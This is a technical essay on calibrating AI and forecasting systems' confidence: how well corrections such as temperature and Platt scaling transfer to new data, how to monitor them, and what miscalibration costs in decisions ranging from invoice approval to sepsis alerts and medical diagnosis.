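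Comparing a corrected AI with an uncorrected crowd can help a customer choose between the two as sold, but it doesn't show that the AI understands the events better, because a simple adjustment might improve the crowd's forecasts just as much. To test that, researchers should fit a separate correction to each side's earlier forecasts, then compare the corrected forecasts on new questions. They could also compare both sides without any correction.

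Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament came closer to this standard. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took separate median forecasts for the ten professionals and for the top bots, chosen by their results on other questions. Some bots may already have corrected their own forecasts, but Metaculus didn't correct either median further. The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the overall difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

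## Whether a correction holds on new cases

A correction that improves past forecasts will improve new ones only if the developer had enough outcomes to fit it and the new cases resemble the old ones.

### How much a flawless record proves

Suppose a system has made n claims at its highest confidence level and all of them came true. Its true error rate, e, could still be above zero. If errors are independent, the chance of a flawless record is (1−e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

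e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A developer therefore needs about 300 claims, all correct, to support a confidence of 99%, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. The bound also gives a cap on confidence, U = 1 − 3/n, which rises with n, the number of claims checked without finding an error.

| Flawless claims | Highest confidence they support |
|---|---|
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 300 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |
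| 3,000 | 99.9% |

Only claims near the top of the confidence scale count toward n. A forecaster with 1,000 resolved questions may have been nearly certain about only 100 of them.

With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. One error in 300 claims therefore lowers the cap to 98.4%, and the system needs about 470 claims in total, with no further errors, to get back to 99%. Record B has 20 errors in 400 claims, so its cap would be about 93%, although 95% of its claims came true.

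A 99% cap after 300 correct claims is deliberately cautious. Someone who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would then give the next claim a 301/302 chance of being true, or 99.7%. The cap slightly worsens the expected score, but it is unlikely to be too high.

Correlated errors weaken the record. If claims come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the number of independent claims is

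effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 claims in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective number of claims is 81 and the cap falls from 99% to 96.3%. If the claims in each group are always all right or all wrong, there are only 30 independent claims and the cap is 90%. The correlation can't be estimated from a record with no errors, so the developer has to judge which claims depend on the same article, event or assumption.

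Overlapping forecasts also reduce the number of independent outcomes. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, asked every week whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would close lower four weeks later. They estimate that their 88 weekly questions amount to about 22 independent outcomes. If a system got all 88 right, those 22 outcomes would support a cap of only 86%, compared with 97% if all 88 were independent.

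Related questions can also make a fitted correction look better than it is. Murphy had 791 outcomes from 355 questions, because many had several deadlines. The calibration test left out one forecast at a time, so other forecasts on the same question could remain in the fitting data. Leaving out whole questions would be a stricter test.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Even a correction fitted to a long record can fail if the new cases differ from those in the record. Suppose that on easy questions a model states 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The developer fits a temperature of 1.34, which lowers the 95% to 90%. On hard questions the model states 90% but is right only 60% of the time. The same temperature lowers the 90% only to 84%, so most of the overconfidence remains.

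The hard questions need a temperature of 5.4. That temperature would lower 95% confidence to 63% on the easy questions, where 90% of the answers are right.

| Questions | Temperature fitted on | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Easy questions | 0.330 | 0.296 |
| Easy | Hard questions | 0.093 | 0.162 |

In this example, the correction that is too weak still helps, while the one that is too strong is worse than none.

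Calibration commonly degrades under distribution shift, according to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues that Afrin and Shihab (2026) cite in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Afrin and Shihab tested language models as judges, which estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. They fitted corrections in one field and tested them in another, using eight fields that included mathematics, summarization and computer code. The table covers 448 such transfers with eight small judges.

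| Correction | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature scaling | One other field | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | One other field | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other fields | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 cases from the new field | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 cases from the new field | 0.278 | 12% |

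Temperature scaling looks safe here partly because the judges were so bad that almost any shift toward 50% helped. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and only one of the corrections did better than that.

Platt corrections borrowed from another field were riskier for better judges. For four stronger models, which started at 0.299, a borrowed correction made the score worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, borrowed corrections worsened the score by 0.052 on average, while a Platt correction fitted to 16 cases from the new field improved it by the same amount. Claude was the only frontier model in the study, so this result is only suggestive.

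Some of the harm came from small samples. Afrin and Shihab fitted each single-field correction on just 24 cases, and in a fifth of the Platt fits the slope fell to almost zero. But 16 cases from the field being tested worked better than 24 from another field, so small samples can't explain all of the harm. Platt scaling probably transfers worse than temperature scaling because its intercept reflects how often answers were correct in the field it was fitted on.

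Comparing accuracy in the two fields gives little warning of a bad transfer. The accuracy gap correlated at 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling, and at only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab show why with the example of a judge that states 25% for half of the answers and 75% for the other half, and is perfectly calibrated in the first field. In the second field, the answers it gives 25% are correct 75% of the time, and the answers it gives 75% are correct 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both fields, but every probability in the second is wrong by 50 points. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labelled cases was a better warning.

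Other studies had more success with similar questions. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a temperature fitted on three sets of multiple-choice questions lowered one model's ECE on a fourth set from 0.121 to 0.068. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that temperature and Platt scaling worked in new domains for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but brought no significant improvement for Llama 3.1. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a temperature fitted on synthetic questions cut the ECE on other synthetic multiple-choice questions from 0.188 to 0.033, but nearly doubled the log loss in one test on public data, from 0.123 to 0.232.

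A correction can still work on new data when its error margins don't. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) corrected judges' scores to rate language models. Applying the correction from one collection of comparisons to two others raised the average rating error only slightly, from 23.0 to 23.9 points on one and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the other. But ranges meant to cover 90% of cases covered only 71% and 82%.

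### Separate fits pulled toward a common one

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied Laya, which gives a probability to each option on a list. The model was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. Using a single temperature raised the overall expected calibration error from 0.073 to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each question type lowered it to 0.039.

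The separate temperatures held up less well on unfamiliar data. Khan and Misri's average ECE, with each question type weighted equally, fell from 0.143 to 0.073 when they split the questions at random, but only to 0.099 when they held out one of their seven test sets at a time. Across 33 versions of the model, separate temperatures helped 31 with random splits and 21 with whole sets held out. Random splits can put near-duplicates in both the fitting and test data, so holding out whole sets is a better guide to new questions. Language models produced all the questions and labels, which may make even that test too easy.

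Fitting a separate correction for each question type takes few labels if the correction is simple. With ten labelled questions of each type, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE to 0.089. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling once there were about 40 per type.

A domain with even fewer outcomes can borrow from the others. This is called partial pooling:

domain's correction = n/(n + k) × its own fit + k/(n + k) × the common fit

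Here n is the number of outcomes in the domain, and a larger k gives the common fit more weight. Suppose k is 50, the common slope is 0.8, and a new domain's first ten outcomes give a slope of 0.2. The domain's own fit gets a weight of one-sixth, so the developer uses a slope of 0.7. If 200 outcomes had given the same slope of 0.2, the developer would use 0.32.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, used this formula with k = 50 to weight language models' forecasts when combining them with those of markets, crowds and statistical models. They made no adjustment until 150 questions had resolved. On 4,974 questions from nine sources, forecasts using weights pooled in this way had a Brier score of 0.0732, compared with 0.0743 for forecasts using a single set of weights. The complete method also beat recalibrated forecasts from the external sources by 0.0025.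 On 1,173 later questions the gain was 0.0023, but the 95% range ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so it could have been due to chance.

Murphy's source offsets worked in a similar way, because a penalty on large offsets kept each source's correction close to the shared one. They brought no clear overall gain for Gemini. The forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, an economic database.

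### Choosing a temperature without labels

In fields such as medicine, labels require expert time. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, replace them with the base model, whose token probabilities are usually better calibrated than those of the post-trained version. Their method, DACA, works in three steps:

1. Run both models on unlabelled questions.
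2. Keep only the questions on which they choose the same answer.
3. Find the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

The second step prevents underconfidence. Suppose that, out of four options, the base model ranks A first and gives B only 10%, while the post-trained model chooses B. No finite temperature can lower the post-trained model's probability for B below 25%, so fitting the temperature to match the 10% pushes it up without limit. But post-training usually improves accuracy, so B is right more than 10% of the time in such cases.

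Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for a temperature fitted to labelled answers. DACA also did better than the labelled fit for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-70B, but worse for Yi-1.5-34B. The labelled fits had few questions per subject, so these results don't show that DACA would beat a temperature fitted to a large labelled set. DACA can also use a base model from another company. With Google's Gemma-3-12B, it cut the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

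DACA depends on the base model being well calibrated on the new questions, which unlabelled data can't confirm. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can avoid this kind of assumption. Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 25% of the time in one possible world and 75% in another, and that the unlabelled data look identical in both. A method that uses only this data must give the same probability in both worlds, so it will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. DACA may also set too low a temperature for hard questions, since the two models probably agree more often on easy ones. Even a few labelled cases are therefore a valuable check.

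*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports mixed results on new cases. When the languages changed, its main label-free method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant that relied on token probabilities did well on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities on new mathematics datasets.

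### When the model changes

Suppose record A came from an old model, and a new version states the same probabilities as often as the old one did but is perfectly calibrated. If the developer still halves the log-odds, users see probabilities that are too low.

| Model states | True with old version | True with new version | Users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 75% |
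| 60% | 55% | 60% | 55% |

The correction worsens the new version's Brier score from 0.103 to 0.113 and its log score from 0.322 to 0.370. It adds 0.0101 of calibration error, as much as it removed from the old version. A user who accepts only claims with confidence above 95% would now accept none, although 99% would be the right confidence for 400 of the 1,000 claims.

Upgrading a model can make its scoring more lenient or stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

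Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls before using it. The developer should not deploy the judge if its scores barely vary, and should rescore the old proposals if it ranks proposals differently, because no recalibration can restore their order. Recalibration is enough only if the whole scale has moved. For the GPT models, a correction fitted on 48 proposals reduced disagreement from 33% to 19% over which of the other proposals passed a threshold. These were quality scores rather than probabilities, but a developer can likewise check whether a new model still separates true claims from false ones before refitting its confidence.

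A correction may need refitting even when the model stays the same. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict ad clicks and found, contrary to its hypothesis, that calibration error didn't grow steadily with time since training for any of them. Refitting on recent data usually helped when the uncorrected model was badly calibrated, which favours regular testing over refitting on a fixed schedule. Discarding old outcomes too soon also leaves a smaller, noisier sample.

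### Monitoring a correction

A developer could use the following procedure, adjusting the numbers to the volume of claims and the cost of errors.

1. Log the original and corrected probabilities for every claim, along with its date, domain and the versions of the model, prompt, search tools and correction. Check that the software applies the intended correction. Laya's settings contained a temperature of 0.1006 for questions with many options, but the software raised it to 0.5.
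2. Wait until a question's deadline before counting its outcome. "Will this happen by December?" can resolve yes in June but can't resolve no until December, so counting early results makes events look too common.
3. After every 200 resolved claims, compare the log and Brier scores of the original and corrected probabilities, overall and in each large domain. Also test a newly fitted correction on claims that played no part in fitting it.
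4. Count failures among the most confident claims. If claims corrected to 99% are well calibrated, four or more failures in 100 should happen only about 2% of the time. If 5% of them really fail, this happens about 74% of the time.
5. Withdraw the correction if the original probabilities have a better log score by more than two standard errors. If step 4 reveals too many failures, lower the cap and refit instead, because removing the correction could make the overconfidence worse.
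6. Suspend the correction when the model, prompt or search tools change. Until new outcomes arrive, use the original probabilities with a cap based on whatever record the new system has.

In the upgrade example, the old correction worsens the log score by an average of 0.048 per claim. With 200 independent claims, that is about 2.9 standard errors, so the test would usually catch it. The developer should decide in advance when to review the results, because someone who checks every day will eventually see a large difference by chance.

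Outcomes can take months to arrive, so developers may also want to watch for changes in the inputs. One method is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a security system, warns that the inputs have changed if the classifier succeeds, but may also have changed if it fails. The correction may still work even when the inputs have clearly changed. In Afrin and Shihab's study, a classifier could typically tell the text of two fields apart perfectly, yet temperature scaling fitted on one field did no harm in 87% of transfers to another.

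### When a crude rule beats a fitted one

Zając and Dyrek found a case in which a simple rule worked much better than fitting a correction. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. Its forecasts that the Nasdaq-100 would fall averaged 48%, but the index fell only about 38% of the time. They corrected each forecast with

corrected log-odds = stated log-odds − average log-odds of Jev's forecasts so far + log-odds of the historical rate

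The historical rate came from index data since 1990, so the rule used no outcomes from Jev's forecasts. It lowered the ECE from 0.101 to 0.015 and the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.236. Platt scaling and isotonic regression were fitted to only 26 to 87 past outcomes. On the later weeks where all methods could be compared, their Brier scores were between 0.246 and 0.280, worse than a constant forecast at the historical rate.

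The simple rule didn't beat that constant either. Jev could barely tell which weeks would precede a fall, so the best forecast was close to the base rate, and 35 years of prices gave a much better estimate of that rate than a few dozen recent outcomes.

The rule also depended on falls staying about as common as they had been since 1990, which they did. If the index had instead fallen 55% of the time, the correction would have made the forecasts much worse, because Jev's original average would have been 7 points too low and the corrected average 19 points too low.

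InfoDelphi's preset shrinkage and the AIA Forecaster's fixed factor of √3 also did better than Platt corrections fitted on other question sets. But the shrinkage lowers confidence and the factor of √3 raises it, so a developer who picked the wrong one could have done more harm than by using a Platt correction fitted on other questions.

A crude rule is most useful when the current system has produced few independent outcomes and there is good outside evidence for the rule, such as a long and stable base rate. With more outcomes, a fitted correction can correct errors that the rule misses. If those outcomes come from a different setting, smoother corrections are safer than isotonic regression, as *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) found.

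The partial-pooling formula can also handle the move from the crude rule to a fitted correction if the crude rule replaces the common fit in the formula. When the developer upgrades the model, n returns to zero and the crude rule applies again.

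## What wrong confidence costs in decisions

Even a correction that holds on new cases is worth little to people who would have acted the same way without it. Its value depends on which decisions they use the probability for and how much harm each kind of mistake does them.

### The action threshold

Suppose a company uses an AI system to estimate the probability that each invoice is correct. The company then either pays the invoice automatically or has a person review it first. A review costs $1, and we assume for now that it always catches a wrong invoice. Paying a wrong invoice costs $100.

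If an invoice has probability p of being correct, paying it automatically costs 100 × (1−p) dollars on average. This is less than the $1 review when p is above 99%. In general, if a wrong approval costs L and a review costs c, automatic approval is cheaper when

p > 1 − c/L

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a wrong payment cost $5, the threshold would be 80%.

Now suppose the system performs as in record A, and the company pays every invoice rated at 99% or more. Only 91% of these are correct, so errors cost an average of $9 per invoice, while a review costs $1. A 95% cap sends them all to review and saves $8 on each. But if a better system rates invoices at 99.5% and 99.5% of them are correct, paying them automatically costs an average of 50 cents each. The same cap would send these to review too, wasting 50 cents per invoice, or $5,000 on 10,000 invoices.

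The table shows the total cost of handling the 1,000 claims in each record.

| | Wrong approval costs $100 | Wrong approval costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Record A, as stated | $4,200 | $855 |
| Record A, 95% cap | $1,000 | $855 |
| Record A, log-odds halved | $1,000 | $780 |
| Record B, as stated | $2,600 | $550 |
| Record B, 95% cap | $1,000 | $550 |
| Record B, log-odds halved | $1,000 | $700 |

When a wrong approval costs $100, no claim in either record is reliable enough to approve automatically, so any correction that sends every claim to review gives the best result. When it costs $5, capping confidence at 95% changes no decisions, because 95% is still above the 80% threshold for approval. Halving the log-odds sends the 90% claims to review, which saves money on record A but wastes it on record B.

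When a decision depends on a single threshold, a confidence cap above that threshold changes no decisions, and a cap below it ends all automatic approval. A company that wants to review every case can do so without changing the probabilities.

Reviewing everything is often sensible when a system is new, because the reviews also show how accurate it is. Suppose the company expects 10,000 invoices rated at 99.5% and doesn't know whether 99.5% or only 91% of them will be correct. If 99.5% are correct, reviewing the first 300 costs $150 more than paying them automatically, and the reviewers should find one or two wrong invoices. If only 91% are correct, they should find about 27, and the company can avoid losing about another $78,000 by reviewing the other 9,700 as well. This is a strong argument for crude caution at the start, but it no longer applies once the reviews have established a track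 record.

### Rare hazards

A floor on predicted risk can be much more expensive. A 2% floor raises an estimate of 0.1% to 2%. Suppose a factory has 10,000 valves, of which 9,900 each have a 0.1% chance of failing this year and 100 each have a 1.5% chance. Replacing a valve costs $1,000 and prevents a failure that would cost $100,000, so replacement is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%.

| Forecasts the factory uses | Valves replaced | Expected total cost |
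|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts | 100 | $1.09 million |
| No forecasts, no replacements | 0 | $1.14 million |
| Forecasts with a 2% floor | 10,000 | $10 million |

With the 2% floor, the factory would do far better to ignore the forecasts. If it could afford to replace only 100 of the 10,000 valves, it couldn't tell which ones to choose, because all of them would show a 2% risk. Replacing 100 at random would prevent 0.11 failures on average, compared with 1.5 if the factory replaced the 100 that most needed it.

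The floor would do no harm if every user of the forecasts acted only on much larger risks, such as 10%. But a developer with many customers seldom knows each one's threshold.

### When a prediction model is worse than none

Doctors face a similar choice when they use a patient's predicted risk to decide on treatment. Medical statisticians measure how well a model supports such decisions by its net benefit:

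net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1−t)

N is the number of patients and t is the risk above which doctors treat. TP is the number of treated patients who have the condition, and FP is the number who don't. The factor t/(1−t) is the harm of a needless treatment relative to the benefit of a needed one. A doctor who treats at risks above 20% is willing to treat four patients needlessly for each one who needs it. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so using a model with a negative net benefit is worse than treating nobody.

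Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated groups of 500,000 patients and found that miscalibration always reduced net benefit. Forecasts that were too extreme sometimes did worse than treating everyone when the treatment threshold was below the share of patients with the condition, and sometimes did worse than treating no one when the threshold was above it. Forecasts that were too moderate never did worse than either policy.

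This is good evidence that when stakes are high, a developer who can't tell which way a system errs risks more by leaving its forecasts too extreme than by making them too moderate. But the moderate forecasts in these simulations were right on average, as they would be after shrinkage toward an accurate base rate. A floor on rare risks makes the average forecast too high, and simulated models that overestimated risk were sometimes worse than treating no one. The 2% floor in the valve example has the same effect.

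Van Calster and Vickers also give a real case. After chemotherapy for advanced testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, which is pointless if only benign tissue remains. Van Calster and Vickers used data on 150 patients in Norway to develop a model that predicts benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Its calibration slope was 0.53, so it was about as overconfident as record A. It did worse than one of the two default policies at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, although they fitted the correction to the same patients they tested it on.

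A simple count can detect this kind of harm. In *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) proves that a model beats treating no one exactly when the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the threshold, and beats treating everyone exactly when the share among unflagged patients is below it. Record A fails the first test at a 99% threshold because only 91% of the claims it would approve are true.

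A model that passes both tests may still need recalibration. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues note in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a miscalibrated model can beat both default policies and still lose much of its potential benefit. Record A is an example at an 80% threshold. Of the 700 claims stated at 90% or 99%, 84% are true, so approving them saves $145 compared with reviewing everything. Approving only the 99% claims would raise the saving to $220.

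### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard for automated systems to warn about because few patients develop it and those who do need treatment urgently. In 2018, the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it was poorly calibrated, with an AUROC of only 0.63. The model raised an alert for 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and only 183 of those had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 alerts. A 12% rate might be good enough if an alert only prompted a quick check and doctors would otherwise have missed the patients with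 sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the first version's at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the systems needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. At Emory Healthcare, where the threshold was 37, 25% of the patients who reached it developed sepsis, so users couldn't read the score as a percentage risk.

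Even the better model produced many false alarms. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff responding to every score above the threshold would have needed 24 to 69 evaluations for each sepsis case that occurred within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* similarly found that, at another threshold, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

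Setting a minimum for the model's scores would make this worse, or change nothing if the minimum were below the alert threshold. Wong and colleagues instead recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example during the eight hours after the first. This reduces interruptions without changing anyone's estimated risk.

### Language models' diagnostic confidence

Language models often state high confidence in wrong medical answers. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with Jev, the commercial model that gave poor stock-market forecasts. GPT-6 Sol answered 83% of 1,373 examination-style questions correctly, and Jev answered 75%. But GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 wrong ones. Jev was that confident in only 48 of its 346 wrong answers.

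Suppose reviewing an answer costs $1 and accepting a wrong one costs $10, so the right confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review is 90%. The table uses the study's results to compare the cost of accepting the most confident answers with the cost of reviewing them.

| Rule | Answers accepted | Wrong | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, at least 90% stated | 726 | 48 | $246 |
| GPT-6 Sol, at least 90% stated | 1,280 | 180 | −$520 |
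| GPT-6 Sol, higher threshold | 725 | about 42 | about $305 |

A user who took GPT-6 Sol's confidence at face value would lose money, but with a higher threshold they would do better with it than with the better-calibrated Jev. Users can set the threshold from a local track record, which can make a miscalibrated model useful without changing its probabilities. The third row is somewhat optimistic because the same questions were used to set the threshold and count the errors.

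Moving the threshold helps only if the model is more confident when it is right. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to about a sixth of its answers, and nearly a quarter of those were wrong. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested older models, found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy, and the models made 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence.

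A threshold that works for one task may also fail on another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev's answers with at least 90% confidence were right 98.5% of the time on examination questions, but 84.6% of the time on descriptions of real patients. The size of the drop is uncertain because the second figure is based on only 13 answers, 11 of them right.

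In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues had six models each answer 2,000 medical questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A hospital that used a single confidence threshold for all questions would therefore tend to accept too many answers to hard questions and review too many answers to easy ones.

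### How people respond to stated confidence

The calculations so far assume that people compare a probability with a threshold, but many users see only a written answer and judge its reliability from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

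Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's actual confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions, given after seeing the model's, didn't improve. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

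Other experiments also suggest that changing an AI's stated confidence has a limited effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, and that its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. Research summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depends more on the accuracy they have observed than on its stated confidence. Hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't improve their accuracy.

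These results weaken the case for capping confidence to protect users. If lower confidence scores make people slightly more doubtful about every answer, they will reject some good answers along with the bad ones.

People can learn to correct for a system's overconfidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and learned the correct answer after each judgement. The AI was right half the time. In the group with an overconfident AI, people accepted 62% of its wrong answers during the first ten trials but only 19% during the last ten. The share of judgements they got right rose from 55% to 87%. Learning was harder for the group whose AI was less accurate when it was more confident, and 44% of that group never learned to judge its answers well.

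Few real users get such quick feedback. Someone who relies on a forecast may wait months for the outcome, and a patient may never discover that a diagnosis was wrong. The experiment also made the AI's confidence unusually informative, so its mistakes were easy to recognise after some practice.

Users who have learned to discount a system's confidence also need to know when its developer changes the correction. Suppose regular users of record A's system have learned to treat 99% as 91%. If the developer then halves the log-odds without telling them, the system shows 91% instead, and they may discount that to 76%.

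### Abstaining and referring cases to people

A system that isn't confident enough can withhold its answer or refer the case to a person. Unlike a cap, both prevent users from acting on a doubtful answer, but both have costs. If leaving an invoice undecided causes a delay that costs $3 and a wrong payment costs $100, the system should abstain when the invoice is less than 97% likely to be correct. With a higher threshold, the system would make fewer errors but withhold more correct answers.

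A developer can't rely on models to abstain unprompted. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's study, the correct option for 162 questions was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% of them and Jev for 10.5%. Jev chose "I don't know" for only 10 of 100 questions about an organ that doesn't exist. Neither model had been told that some questions might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier study in which telling GPT-4o about this possibility raised the share of unanswerable questions it recognised from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%.

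Referral works only if the person is more likely to be right. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability h on the cases in question, and the reviewer's answer replaces the system's. Referral then lowers the expected cost when

h − p > c/L

If a review costs $1 and an error costs $100, the reviewer has to be at least one percentage point more accurate than the system to justify the review. If the reviewer is always right, h is 1 and the rule becomes the original 99% threshold.

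*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested referral on questions ranging from factual research to detecting deception. Each question was sent to people or to GPT-5-mini based on how confident each was, after both confidences were corrected with isotonic regression. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, barely better than the model alone at 68.9%. Only 8.9% of the questions were ones that the people got right and the model got wrong, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them.

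The model was right on 37.7% of the questions where it was least confident, while people working alone were right on 28.4% of them. At the invoice company's prices, referring such cases to people would have cost about $10 more per case than using the model's answers. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They didn't get significantly better at catching its errors. The participants were online workers, and specialists would probably have done better on questions in their own fields.

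Specialists make both kinds of mistake too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a randomised study in which doctors used AI to assess videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. The doctors disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice.

Reviewers with limited time should first see the cases with the largest expected losses, which are not always those with the lowest confidence. A $50,000 invoice with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $500, while a $100 invoice with a 20% chance has an expected loss of $20. Capping confidence at 95% would distort this ranking. A $50,000 invoice with a true error rate of 0.1% would appear to have an expected loss of $2,500 instead of $50, so it would rank above a $10,000 invoice with a 20% chance of being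 wrong, which has an expected loss of $2,000.

### Separating belief from caution

A probability estimates how likely something is, while how sure a person needs to be before acting depends on the harm from being wrong. The main argument against making probabilities deliberately cautious is that one forecast can guide several decisions, and being wrong can do more harm in some than in others. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that flags neurocritical-care patients at high risk of dying in hospital. Nearly 70% of the patients it flagged survived to discharge. A 30% risk of death may justify closer monitoring, but the study warns against using the flag to limit treatment. Raising the predicted risks to encourage monitoring could lead doctors to limit treatment for patients who would have survived.

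Caution can also accumulate when people don't disclose it. If a developer doubles a 1% risk estimate to be safe, a hospital doubles the result and a doctor doubles it again, the patient appears to have an 8% risk. Nobody in the chain can tell how much of that figure comes from evidence.

Training can also accidentally make a model overestimate risk. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease. Oversampling the rare cases during training made the average predicted risk about 18 times too high. Correcting the intercept fixed the average and lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. Doctors could then choose a low threshold if they wanted to catch more cases. But the highest predicted risks were still too high, and the model offered no benefit at thresholds above 28%.

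After a system has made 300 claims without an error, a 99.7% estimate that the next one is true can be reasonable, and capping it at 99% adds a margin of safety. At 99.7%, reviewing the claim is cheaper than approving it unreviewed only if a wrong approval costs more than about 300 times as much as a review. A company that fears one mistake could bankrupt it can justify a review by counting that loss at its full cost, without lowering the estimate. Doubt about the system's reasoning, however, can justify a lower estimate, because it affects how likely the claim is to be true.

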